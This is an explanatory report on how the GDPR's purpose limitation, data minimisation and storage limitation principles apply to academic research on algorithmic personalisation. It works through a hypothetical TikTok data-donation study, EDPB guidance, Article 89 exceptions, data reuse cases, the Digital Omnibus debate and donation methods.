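# Purpose limitation, data minimisation and storage limits in GDPR-governed research on algorithmic personalisation

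## The three principles and the data that personalisation research collects

Purpose limitation, data minimisation and storage limitation are three principles of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied in every member state since 25 May 2018. They require anyone who collects information about people to state what it is for, collect only what that purpose needs, and stop keeping it in identifiable form once the purpose no longer needs it. The principles apply to university research as well as to business. All three affect research on algorithmic personalisation, the study of how software picks different content for different people, because this research uses detailed records of what individuals saw and did online.

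### What a recommender does and what researchers collect

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items, such as videos, news stories or products, for a user. It usually works from behavioural data, meaning records of what a person saw, clicked, watched, rated, searched for or bought. For example, a video app may log how long each user stays with each clip, use those logs to estimate which clips the user is likely to watch next, and show the likeliest first. Personalisation is selection that differs from person to person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national data protection regulators, covers the practice in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The EDPB's concerns include the accuracy of what platforms infer about their users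 and how little of it users can see.

Each user of such a system has their own feed, and only the company holds the logs of all of them. To find out whether the system shows more political content to some people than to others, an outside researcher must know what it showed to each of many people. To find out why, the researcher must also know what those people did beforehand, since someone who watches every political clip to the end will probably get more of them. The researcher therefore wants much the same records as the platform holds.

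Researchers collect these data in six main ways. They run their own accounts, often automated, and log what the platform serves to those accounts. They ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records pages as the volunteers see them. In a data donation, participants obtain their own records from a platform and share some or all of them with the researchers. Some platforms offer interfaces for automated queries, and the DSA lets researchers approved by a national regulator request data that platforms do not publish. Some teams build a recommender, recruit people to use it and keep the logs. Others download a dataset that someone else has published. Researcher-run accounts come closest to avoiding personal data, though even their logs contain the names and faces of people who made the videos.

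In a hypothetical data-donation study, a university team wants to measure how much political content TikTok's feed shows its users. It recruits 400 adult volunteers. Each volunteer uses their right under Article 15 of the GDPR to request a copy of their data from TikTok, then gives the team their watch history, a list of the videos the account played, with dates and times. The team labels each video as political or not and calculates the percentage of political videos in each volunteer's history. If each volunteer plays 100 videos a day, 60 days of history from all 400 come to 2.4 million rows.

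### Personal data, controller and legal basis

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", that is, a living human being. A person who is not named is still identifiable if someone could identify them indirectly, for example through an online identifier or location data. The 400 watch histories are therefore personal data even if the team replaces each name with a code and locks the list of codes away. This is pseudonymisation, and the university can still use the list to tell whose history is whose. The data would fall outside the GDPR only if they were anonymised, so that nobody could reasonably identify anyone from them, and behavioural records are hard to anonymise.

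"Processing" includes collecting, consulting, combining, sharing and simply storing data, so a university that leaves an old file on a server is still processing it.

The controller is the person or body that "determines the purposes and means of the processing". In academic research this is typically the university, and two universities that design a study together are joint controllers. TikTok remains the controller of its own logs. A university outside the EU can also be subject to the GDPR if it monitors the behaviour of people inside the EU. The controller must comply with the principles of Article 5 and be able to demonstrate that it does. Regulators can fine breaches of those principles up to €20 million, or 4% of worldwide turnover for a company if that is more. But each country decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies, which include many universities.

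Every act of processing also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), still a consultation draft, treat consent, legal obligation, public interest and legitimate interests as the relevant ones for research. A public-interest task must be based on EU or national law. Legitimate interests require more of the controller's own judgement. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which cover only this ground, the controller must have a lawful, clearly stated interest, need the data to pursue it, and find that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Public authorities cannot use this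 ground for their official tasks, which may rule it out for a state university.

The TikTok team relies on consent. It also needs an exception to Article 9, which generally prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions or other sensitive matters. A record of which political videos someone watched, and how often, may well reveal such opinions, so the team asks for explicit consent, which is one of the exceptions. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a plain-language summary of the draft guidelines, warns that agreeing to take part in a study, which research ethics requires, is different from consenting to the use of one's data under the GDPR. The volunteers' form should keep the two separate. Article 5 still applies even if all 400 volunteers consent, so the team may not collect more data than it needs or keep the data indefinitely.

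### The wording of the three principles

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), allows controllers to keep data "in a form which permits identification of data subjects" (the people the data describe) for "no longer than is necessary" for those purposes.

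The word "purposes" occurs in all three clauses, and the second and third cannot be applied without the first, because data can only be necessary for something. Suppose the TikTok team states its purpose as measuring the share of political videos in volunteers' feeds during the two months before a national election. It then needs two months of watch history but no private messages, and its need for identifiable records ends some time after it has published the results and others have had a chance to check them. If it instead writes "research on social media use", almost any record looks relevant and the work has no clear end. The other two principles would then barely limit what the team collects or how long it keeps it, which is why the requirement that purposes be "specified" matters so much. This requirement makes exploratory work harder, because researchers often learn which variables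 matter only by looking at the data.

Purpose limitation restricts what else the TikTok team may do with the histories. A colleague might want to search them for videos about dieting, for example, which is not what the volunteers signed up for. Data minimisation requires the team to decide which fields and dates the measurement needs. The data must be adequate for the purpose, so the principle sets a minimum as well as a maximum. A watch history may mix videos that the feed served with videos that the volunteer looked up. If the team drops the search records to protect the volunteers, it may be unable to separate the two, and the resulting number may not measure the feed. Storage limitation requires the team to decide when to destroy the list that links codes to people and when to delete the histories themselves.

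Platforms face a similar difficulty. Finck and Biega (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, examined whether these two principles can work in systems that depend on large amounts of data. They concluded that common practice appears to conflict with both principles, but that such systems could technically manage with much less data than they use.

### Article 89: exceptions in return for safeguards

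The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research, through exceptions spread across the regulation. A controller that relies on them must be able to show that its work is genuinely scientific, and Article 89(1) requires it to protect the people in its data with appropriate safeguards.

| Ordinary rule | What changes for research | Where |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse for an incompatible purpose | Reuse for research counts as compatible | Article 5(1)(b) |
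| No identifiable storage beyond what the purpose needs | Longer storage solely for research | Article 5(1)(e) |
| Ban on processing sensitive data, such as political opinions | EU or national law may lift the ban | Article 9(2)(j) |
| Duty to inform people whose data came from another source | No duty where informing them is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research | Article 14(5)(b) |
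| Right to erasure | No right where erasure would probably prevent or seriously impair the research | Article 17(3)(d) |
| Right to object | No right where a public-interest task requires the research | Article 21(6) |
| Rights of access, correction, restriction and objection | EU or national law may limit them | Article 89(2) |

Articles 9(2)(j) and 89(2) have no effect until a legislature acts on them, so researchers in different member states can have different freedoms under the same regulation. If a project also serves an aim other than research, the limits on individual rights apply only to the research part under Article 89(4).

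The safeguards follow an order of preference. Researchers must use data that do not identify anyone if they can reach their aim with such data. Otherwise, they should pseudonymise the data, provided they can still reach their aim. In the EDPB's draft, directly identifying data are a last resort, for cases where they are strictly necessary and proportionate. The TikTok team computes a share per person, so it has to know which rows belong to the same volunteer, but it can use codes instead of names. Depending on the risks, the EDPB also expects measures such as ethical review, confidentiality agreements or a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers analyse data that they cannot download.

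Data minimisation does not appear in the table because it has no research exception. Article 89(1) requires research safeguards to ensure respect for this principle in particular. This makes sense as a trade-off, since researchers may reuse data for new questions and keep them for longer. Both increase the risk to the people described, so the law limits how much identifying detail researchers have in the first place.

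Article 85(2) offers researchers a possible exemption separate from Article 89. It requires member states to provide exemptions for "academic" expression, alongside journalism, art and literature, where these are necessary to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Those exemptions can extend to the principles of Article 5, including minimisation. The regulation does not define academic expression, and how far researchers can rely on the exemption depends on national law.

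### Reproducing, replicating and open data

The principles are harder to satisfy when a study is checked by reproducing or replicating it. Reproducing a study means rerunning its analysis on the same data, while replicating it means repeating the study on new data. A second team would reproduce the TikTok result by running the first team's code on the 400 histories and getting the same political share, and would replicate it by recruiting its own volunteers.

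Reproducing a study from its original records catches errors in the code, the labelling or the decision to exclude certain participants. Replication tests whether a finding holds for other people at another time. It is a poor substitute for reproduction in research on recommender systems because companies keep changing the software. If a replication a year later finds half as much political content, the first team may have made a mistake, TikTok may have changed its feed, or an election may have ended, and nobody can rule out the mistake without the original records.

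Open data, meaning datasets that anyone can download, help other teams reproduce and replicate a study. A team reproducing the study needs the records, while a team replicating it needs to see how the first team turned them into a measurement, for instance which videos it counted as political, to build a comparable study. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2020), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, wrote that research "depends on the exchange of ideas, knowledge and information". But once the first team has posted 400 watch histories online, it cannot hold the people who download them to the original purpose or recall their copies on a deletion date. Under the EDPB's draft, a controller may give others anonymised data while keeping an identifiable version, if it has a reason such as the reproducibility of results.

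### Which sources bind

Under Article 99, the GDPR is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on its interpretation, and the Court's judgments bind national courts and regulators. EDPB guidelines do not bind courts or universities, but they are influential because the regulators who write them would also handle a volunteer's complaint. A university that departs from them should be ready to explain why.

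Guidelines 1/2026, the most relevant for research, are not yet final. The EDPB adopted the consultation version on 15 April 2026, invited comments until 26 June, and had not published a final version by early December. Finalising them could take a long time, since the EDPB needed a year for its guidelines on the DSA and 25 months for those on legitimate interests. According to a note by the law firm Baker Botts, *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026), the final version will be the EDPB's authoritative interpretation. Until then, the draft is the best available evidence of how regulators read the research provisions, but its details may change. It also doesn't cover national research laws, which researchers have to look up separately.

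The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) explains that the package would put a definition of scientific research into the GDPR for the first time. The two members of the European Parliament leading on the file have proposed opposing versions of the definition. The member states' governments settled their negotiating position in October 2026 and want to keep the current definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, of 27 November 2026, asked the negotiators to make sure that the definition of scientific research covers reproducibility research. This would make clear that a second team rerunning the TikTok analysis can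 use the research exceptions too, even though it adds no new finding.

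## Purpose limitation: stating the research question and reusing data for another

The GDPR treats the reuse of personal data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose. Many organisations describe their data analysis as research, so it matters which of them qualify.

### Who can use the research exceptions

The GDPR does not define scientific research. Recital 159, part of the preamble that guides courts' interpretation, calls for a broad reading that includes applied research, technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB says the concept may not be stretched beyond its common meaning, and its draft guidelines on research list six factors for controllers to weigh.

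The table below applies the factors to the TikTok study, a platform's experiment and a retailer's analysis. In the experiment, a video platform shows a random group of its users fewer political videos, compares them with other users and publishes the results in a journal. The retailer's analysis is the EDPB's counter-example, in which a company studies its online customers' purchases and website visits to plan its marketing.

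| Factor | What the EDPB looks for | University's TikTok study | Platform's published experiment | Retailer's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A systematic approach, with a hypothesis or, in exploratory work, a stated objective | Yes | Yes, if the plan came first | Not discussed |
| Ethics | The field's ethical standards, including the idea of consent to take part | Yes, after ethical review | Doubtful if users never agreed to take part | No independent review |
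| Verifiability | Methods, data and conclusions open to criticism, and results shared | Yes | Partly, if the data stay secret | No, unpublished |
| Independence | Qualified researchers who are free to choose questions and methods and to publish | Yes | Depends on who can block publication | No, marketing staff |
| Aim | Growth of society's knowledge and wellbeing, even alongside a commercial interest | Yes | Yes, for the published research | Purely commercial |
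| Contribution | Potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in novel ways | Yes | Yes | None apparent |

A controller whose work meets all six factors can presume that the work is scientific research. If the work meets only some of them, the controller must explain why it should still count, and the case is stronger the more factors the work meets.

Even a university team would lack the independence that the research rules require if a political party paid for the TikTok study and could stop the team from publishing. When a study does qualify, the rules also cover supporting tasks, such as contacting possible volunteers, labelling videos and replacing names with codes, as long as these have a clear scientific objective.

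The platform's experiment is harder to classify. The EDPB applies the independence factor to companies as well as universities, so the platform's researchers must be free to publish whatever they find. If managers can hold back results that embarrass the company, the experiment has a weak claim to independence, even though this result appeared in a journal. The platform may protect trade secrets, such as its ranking code, but outsiders still need enough information to criticise the work. The experiment is also weak on ethics, because accepting an app's terms of use is probably not the kind of consent to take part that research ethics requires.

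The EDPB describes a company that does meet the standard. A start-up that studies bias in generative AI applies for a foundation grant that requires established methods, ethical review and public results. It then runs the project with a university faculty and publishes a peer-reviewed paper.

The platform may also use its experiment to decide which version of the feed to keep. That use is much closer to the retailer's analysis, and does not become research because the platform publishes a paper.

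### Stating the research question

The primary purpose is the one for which a controller collects the data. Any later use outside that purpose is further processing. The wording of the purpose therefore determines what researchers can do with the data before they need to ask whether a new use is allowed.

If the TikTok team also wants to test whether the share of political videos depends on what users watched earlier, it should say so in the stated purpose. If it had only promised to estimate an average, a volunteer could reasonably object to an analysis that relates their viewing habits to their feed.

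Researchers who do not yet have a hypothesis can state an objective instead. For example, the objective "to find out which viewing habits are associated with a high share of political videos" leaves the analysis fairly open but excludes a study of dieting videos.

A controller may also collect data for several purposes at once. The TikTok team would do well to include letting other researchers check its results, because under the EDPB's draft, sharing data with another controller is further processing unless sharing was one of the primary purposes at the time of collection.

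### Reusing data for a new question

When researchers want to use existing data for something new, they need to answer these questions in order:

1. Does the primary purpose already cover the new use? If it does, they can proceed on the original terms.
2. If it does not, is the new use scientific research? If it is, the law presumes that it is compatible with the original purpose. If it is not, the controller must test whether the two are compatible.
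3. Which legal basis in Article 6 covers the new use?
4. If the data are sensitive, which exception in Article 9 covers the new use?
5. Are the Article 89 safeguards in place, and do the people concerned know about the new purpose?

Under the compatibility test in Article 6(4), a controller has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, what the new use could mean for the people concerned and what safeguards exist. Researchers can skip this test because reuse for scientific research is presumed compatible under Article 5(1)(b). The presumption applies whatever the original purpose was, so it would cover a shop's delivery records that economists want to study. It also covers archiving in the public interest, historical research and statistics.

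#### Compatibility and legal basis

Whether compatible reuse also needs its own legal basis is less clear. Under recital 50, a compatible use requires "no separate legal basis" from the one that allowed the collection, and further processing for research should count as lawful. On a literal reading, researchers who had answered question 2 would also have answered question 3.

The EDPB reads the presumption that research reuse is compatible more narrowly. It accepts that a controller can often keep the original legal basis, but the controller must first check that this basis suits the new use. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned against confusing compatibility with lawfulness. The structure of the regulation supports them, since Article 5 treats lawfulness and purpose limitation as separate principles and recitals cannot override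 articles. The presumption therefore helps researchers less than it first appears to, because someone who skips the compatibility test may still have to obtain new consent.

Public interest and legitimate interests can usually serve as the legal basis for a new study too. Both depend on what the controller is doing and why, and the EDPB gives research significant weight when a controller balances its interests against those of the people in the data. In one EDPB example, a private institute collects public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. It later wants to use the posts to build a spelling app for dialect speakers and study how their writing improves. The institute skips the compatibility test, balances the interests again and concludes that it may go ahead.

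Consent often does not cover a new study, because it is valid only for what the person agreed to. If the new study goes beyond that, the controller must ask again or find another legal basis. A team that asked its volunteers for consent may therefore have less freedom to reuse their data than a team that relied on a public-interest task without asking. The TikTok team could try to switch to another basis for a second study, but volunteers who were told that the decision was theirs would be unlikely to expect this. Controllers that rely on legitimate interests have to take such expectations into account.

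#### Transfers and commercial products

The presumption also covers transfers between controllers. If the TikTok team gives its histories to a second university for that university's own research, neither has to test compatibility. Each still needs a legal basis, and an Article 9 exception if the data are sensitive. The same applies when a company gives its logs to researchers, although a platform sharing them under the DSA must also follow the DSA's limits on permitted purposes.

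The presumption does not apply when research data go into a commercial product, because it depends on the purpose of the new use. A company can pay for research, and anyone can act on published findings that contain no personal data. But a company that uses the volunteers' records to improve its own service is no longer doing research with them, and the compatibility test applies again. According to *Mission without definition no more?*, an analysis on Wolters Kluwer's blog, the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 similarly excludes company research aimed at "developing, enhancing or optimising products or services" from scientific research. That law does not control the meaning of the GDPR, but it shows that legislators have distinguished scientific research from product improvement.

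### Broad and dynamic consent

Researchers who expect to reuse data can plan for it when they ask for consent. With broad consent, people agree to the use of their data in an area of research before the individual projects are known. With dynamic consent, researchers ask again for each new project or stage, once they know what it involves.

Broad consent comes from recital 33 of the GDPR, which recognises that researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. The EDPB requires the research area to be described precisely enough for the controller to work out which data are necessary and for people to understand what they are agreeing to, so it does not accept "scientific research" as a description. It gives medical research in oncology and sociological research in criminology as examples of acceptable areas. A controller can also define the area by the expected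 result, such as genetic research to find better treatments.

These examples are fields within a discipline, but they are still fairly broad, and oncology alone covers a very large number of studies. None of them concerns online platforms. By analogy, "social science" would probably be too wide for watch histories, while "research on how social media platforms select political content" would probably be acceptable. "Research on algorithmic personalisation" is a borderline case. Volunteers would know that researchers will study what feeds show to whom, but not whether the subject is politics, health, shopping or sex, and people who are happy to help with one of these may not want to help with another.

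The EDPB expects controllers to compensate for a less specific purpose with extra safeguards. They should publish details of each new project, for example on a web page, and offer people updates, for example by newsletter. They should also assess whether to set an expiry date for the consent, put an independent trustee in charge of access, or have an oversight body that includes participants' representatives review proposed projects. Before each project, the controller must check that it falls within the agreed area and what people would reasonably expect. Several controllers can rely on the same broad consent.

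In one of the EDPB's examples, a group of university hospitals builds a shared database of pseudonymised patient records. The patients consent to research in a broad range of named medical disciplines, and the hospitals ask them again before adding another. An ethics committee must approve each project. The hospitals collect new records for only five years before renewing consent, but may use existing records for a longer, fixed period. The example suggests that consent can cover a fairly wide area of research if supervision is strict. A small university team with a two-year grant may struggle to provide the same supervision.

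Dynamic consent gives participants more control and suits long studies in which researchers stay in touch with them. However, the team must keep contact details, which makes it harder to separate the data from people's identities. Some participants will not answer new consent requests, and researchers cannot treat silence as agreement. Those who do answer may differ from those who do not, so each new study could have a smaller and less representative sample than the one before.

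A team can combine the two methods by obtaining broad consent for an area of research and asking again when a project falls outside it. People can withdraw their consent under either method. Earlier processing remains lawful, but the controller must stop using the data and delete or anonymise them unless another legal basis justifies keeping them.

### Three ways to reuse the TikTok histories

Suppose the TikTok team has published its estimate, and three people ask to use the 400 watch histories.

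#### A second study of political content

A member of the team wants to know whether the political videos in the feeds favoured one party. The stated purpose was to estimate how much political content people saw, so answering this question is further processing, though it is closely related to that purpose. The presumption of compatibility applies because the new analysis is research.

Whether the team needs new consent depends on the consent form. If the volunteers agreed only to the original measurement, the team should ask them again. If they gave broad consent to research on political content in social media feeds, that covers the new study. The team should then check that volunteers would expect this analysis, because the party whose videos someone watches reveals more about their opinions than the overall share of political videos does. After that, it can announce the project on its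 web page and begin.

#### A study of eating disorders

A psychologist at the same university wants to find out whether TikTok showed more dieting videos to volunteers who had already watched some. This has little to do with the original question, but it is still research, so the presumption of compatibility applies as it does to the study of party bias.

The volunteers' consent to a study of politics does not cover the psychologist's study. Even broad consent to research on political content would not, because the new study falls outside that area. The psychologist needs new consent from each volunteer, and it must be explicit because the watch histories could now reveal something about a person's health. National law may offer another route for using sensitive data, but a volunteer who signed up for a study of politics would have good reason to feel misled.

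Asking again may also distort the results. If 240 of the 400 agree, those who have had an eating disorder may be underrepresented, since they have the most reason to refuse. The psychologist also has to consider whether everyone can consent freely. In an EDPB example about a neurological disease, researchers consult a patients' organisation on this and exclude those who are too ill to decide. Recruiting new volunteers for a study of dieting videos might be simpler and would probably produce better data.

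#### Training a company's recommender

A start-up that runs a video app offers to pay for the histories to train its recommender. It aims to keep its users watching, it does not plan to publish anything, and its product managers decide what to test. The start-up resembles the EDPB's retailer, so the presumption does not apply.

The university would have to carry out the compatibility test, and the proposal would very likely fail. The volunteers gave the university sensitive records for a study of political content, and a commercial recommender has nothing to do with why they took part. Their consent does not cover it either. The start-up would need to get their consent to this specific use, either directly or through the university.

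The answer could change if the start-up and the university designed a study together and published the results. The study might test, for example, whether a recommender can work well without showing people more of what they already agree with. Training a model on the histories for that study could be research, but the volunteers would still have to consent. Putting the trained model into the start-up's app afterwards would be a new purpose, and it would then also matter whether the model still contains personal data.

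### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus also addresses the boundary between research and product development. It would define scientific research, confirm that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose, and treat research as a legitimate interest.

#### The Commission's definition

Wyber quotes the proposed Article 4(38) in full. It begins with "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

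This definition covers three of the EDPB's six factors (ethics, aim and contribution) but does not require a systematic method, verifiable results or independent researchers. A platform that tested a new version of its feed and never published the results could argue that it was applying existing knowledge in a novel way for its users' wellbeing. The retailer would find that argument harder to make, but the definition gives regulators fewer grounds to reject it than the EDPB's factors do.

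The data protection regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS, nevertheless supported the idea in Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted in February 2026. According to the EDPB's press release, *Digital Omnibus*, they favoured harmonising the notion of scientific research and making related changes because these increase legal certainty. They had reservations about details. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they wanted to add the words "where and insofar" to a proposed exemption from the duty to inform people about research, so that it would apply only to the extent that informing them is impossible or would seriously hinder the research. The EDPB published its six factors two months after the opinion and cited the Commission's proposal as a source, so it appears to regard the proposed definition as compatible with a stricter test.

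#### The Council's text

The member states' first draft in the Council, in early 2026, dropped the definition and kept only a recital with some elements to consider, such as a methodical approach. Several governments then asked for more, and the Council's presidency put forward a new proposal on research.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which the presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 22 June, contains a later version. Its recital 28 lists factors close to the EDPB's. Controllers can take account of the research's purpose, method, ethical standards, transparency and verifiability. Researchers should work independently and without undue pressure. Transparency could include publishing results, subject to trade secrets and intellectual property. Companies can carry out or commission research, and its results can serve commercial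 purposes, but the controller must justify the research label case by case.

Recital 29 of the June text would still exempt researchers from testing compatibility, and adds that they must comply with the GDPR's principles and the Article 89 safeguards. Lawfulness is one of those principles, so researchers would probably still have to check their legal basis separately. In the Commission's recital 32, research "pursues a legitimate interest". In the Council's more cautious version, processing for research may be necessary for a legitimate interest, and all the other conditions of that legal basis still apply. Governments agreed their final mandate four months later, so some of this wording may have changed.

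#### The amendments in Parliament

The two lead members with opposing definitions are Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and Marina Kaljurand of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). Wyber reports that their earlier joint draft of June 2026 left the Commission's definition largely unchanged. Salla's version follows the definition of research and development used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Kaljurand's version removes the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to independent work in the public interest.

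Wolters Kluwer's analysis covers 22 amendments to the definition. Four would delete it. Eight would keep development activities in it, while some S&D, left-wing and far-right members would remove the explicit reference to them. An S&D amendment to the recitals would keep research "functionally separated from commercial monetization, tracking, or profiling activities", which would exclude most of what a company does with its own recommender. EPP amendments would include original investigation aimed at a specific practical objective and drop the requirement that research benefit society.

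Members also disagree about AI development, which includes training a recommender. Amendments from the liberal Renew group would confirm that developing and testing AI systems can be a subject of research if the work meets the general conditions. Some members would limit this to the period before a system reaches the market, and members on the far left and far right would exclude AI development altogether.

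The versions would probably treat a platform's unpublished test of its own feed differently:

| Version | Main requirements | Would the unpublished test count as research? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Contribution to knowledge or novel application, benefit to society, ethical standards | Possibly |
| Council, June 2026 | Similar aims, plus method, transparency, verifiability and independence as elements to weigh | Unlikely |
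| Salla | The OECD's template for research and development | Possibly, as applied research |
| Kaljurand | Independent work in the public interest | Almost certainly not |

The TikTok study would probably qualify under all four, although the Commission's opening phrase creates some doubt. An audit of a feed may give the public important information without supporting innovation, and it is unclear whether "can also support innovation" is a condition or only an illustration.

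#### The arguments over a definition

Research organisations mostly want a definition. Wyber, writing for Knowledge Rights 21, which represents researchers, universities and libraries, argues that deleting it would leave regulators and courts to decide case by case, prolonging the uncertainty researchers already face. A definition in the GDPR could also influence EU copyright law and a planned law on the European Research Area. Science Europe, which represents research funders and research organisations, wants the definition to depend on the nature and methods of the work, not on its expected contribution to innovation, and to cover basic and exploratory research explicitly. That would help projects such as the TikTok study, which begin with a question about how a system behaves and have no product in mind.

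Digital-rights groups fear that a wide definition of research would let companies use the research exceptions for ordinary business. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, called the Commission's text an "attempt to expand" the concept in *The Digital Omnibus* and welcomed the text's removal from the Council's first draft in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Some researchers share the concern. FuJo, a media research institute at Dublin City University, told an Irish parliamentary committee in its *Opening statement on the Digital Omnibus package* that the proposal blurs the boundary between commercial activity and research in the public interest.

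The privacy group noyb objects to the whole package, which it believes removes protections mainly to benefit large technology and AI companies. Its *Ranking*, published in October 2026, grades more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on cookies and electronic communications. The EPP scored worst, and only S&D, the Left and the Greens scored clearly above zero. The grades reflect noyb's own view of what protects privacy and are not specific to research.

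Both sides have a point, and their demands are more compatible than they look. A definition that includes method, verifiability and independence would let researchers know in advance, as they need to, whether their work qualifies, without covering a platform's routine product tests. The Council's June text comes closest to this, but it would let controllers weigh these elements themselves, so a company could still give little weight to any it fails to meet.

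#### Where the file stands

In March 2026 the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year. The Digital Omnibus is unlikely to meet that deadline. The Council announced its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but White reported that negotiations cannot start until Parliament has one too. Parliament's lead members presented their draft in July, and negotiations over amendments were to follow after the summer (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026). The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for the second November session lists votes on two other simplification packages but not on this one, and on 27 November Science Europe still described the negotiations as upcoming.

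## Deciding what to collect: data minimisation in study design

Once a research team has fixed its purpose, it can work out which data it needs, how to collect them, which fields to keep and how many people to recruit. The GDPR gives no figures or lists of permitted fields for these decisions. *GDPR in research*, guidance from Radboud University in the Netherlands, advises researchers to document their choices and leave out any data they cannot justify.

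### Three ways to observe a feed

Researchers who want to see what a recommender shows people mostly choose between running their own accounts, giving volunteers a browser extension and asking for data donations.

| Method | What it records | About whom | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-run accounts | What the platform serves to an invented user | Mainly people who made or appear in the videos | What real users see |
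| Browser extension | Pages as volunteers see them, including the order of posts | Volunteers and anyone in their feeds | Anything before installation, in other browsers or in the phone app |
| Data donation | The platform's log of a volunteer's past activity | Volunteers and anyone the log mentions | Anything the platform leaves out, such as why it chose a video |

Researcher-run accounts suit questions about cause. A team can run two accounts that are identical except that one plays political videos to the end, then compare their feeds. But these accounts cannot show how much political content real users get, because that depends on what those users do, so the TikTok team needs volunteers.

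Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, used both programmed accounts and real users' data to check the exports that platforms give their users. The programmed accounts watched 20 to 25 short videos per session and liked some at random, over about thirty sessions on each platform. Compared with the researchers' logs, TikTok's exports contained every video and every like, while Instagram's left out videos from its Reels feed. Only the real users' exports showed that some long-standing TikTok users received about 180 days of history and others about 455, even within the same country.

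Extensions and donations both involve real users, but they cover different periods. Wedel (2026) points out in *Data donations* that donated records already exist when researchers ask for them, so the study cannot have changed how people behaved. They also cover every device on which someone used the platform. An extension starts recording only once it is installed, and volunteers may browse differently because they know about it. But it can capture the content itself, whereas donated exports often contain only identifiers that researchers must look up.

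None of the three collection methods is always the least intrusive. For example, a browser extension that sends only the identifiers of posts from news outlets collects less than a donation of someone's whole data export.

### How a data donation works

Participants in a data donation study can obtain their data under either of two rights. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their data, including data the platform has inferred about them. Article 20 lets them receive the data they provided in a machine-readable format and pass it to another controller, if the platform's processing was automated and relied on consent or a contract. Platforms usually meet both obligations with a downloadable file.

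The file may contain years of private messages, so researchers should avoid receiving all of it. Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation*, proposed a procedure in five steps:

1. The researchers recruit participants and decide which platforms' exports can answer the question.
2. Each participant requests an export and saves it on their own device.
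3. Software on the device extracts the relevant variables.
4. The participant sees the result and decides whether to consent.
5. The device sends only those variables to the researchers.

The framework also lists possible errors, some of which come from the choice of export. The paper's example is a study of whether Dutch teenagers feel different emotions at home and elsewhere. Instagram records a location only when a user adds one to a post, which happens too rarely to tell who is at home, while Google's location history logs places continuously. A team that collected the Instagram locations would hold personal data that could not answer its question, and so would fail the "adequate" part of data minimisation.

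*Port* (Boeschoten, de Schipper and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source tool of the same name that carries out steps 3 to 5. The researchers write a short program that runs in the participant's web browser. It checks the file, extracts the chosen fields and displays them in a table. The participant can delete rows before clicking to donate or refuse. The researchers can see that a participant deleted rows, but not which ones. The program can also summarise data before sending them, for example by turning a detailed location history into the distance travelled each month.

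In some earlier studies, participants uploaded the whole export and the researchers removed identifying details afterwards. Local extraction is better for data minimisation because the university never holds the rest of the export. The university is probably still the controller for the processing on the participant's device, though, because it decides what the program does. Port also records when participants click and how they move through the pages, which helps the team find confusing instructions. The team should decide whether it needs those records too.

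With a newer method that requires no download, TikTok users in the European Economic Area and the UK can authorise a direct transfer of their data to an approved app, once or continuously. TikTok tells applicants to select only the categories that are strictly necessary, but those categories are broad. TikTok's *Data Types* lists browsing history under an "Activity" category that also contains searches, comments, likes and purchases. A university that needed only watch history would therefore also receive search terms and have to delete them. Direct transfer is much easier for participants, so it may produce a larger and less skewed sample, but the university would collect more data about each person.

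### Who completes a donation

Few people complete a data donation. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (Wedel and Ohme, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 2,318 German adults, who were offered €5 for a first donation and €3 for each further one. Of the 845 who used TikTok, 49 (5.8%) donated a usable watch history. When the researchers invited everyone again about six months later, 41 of those 49 did not donate TikTok data again.

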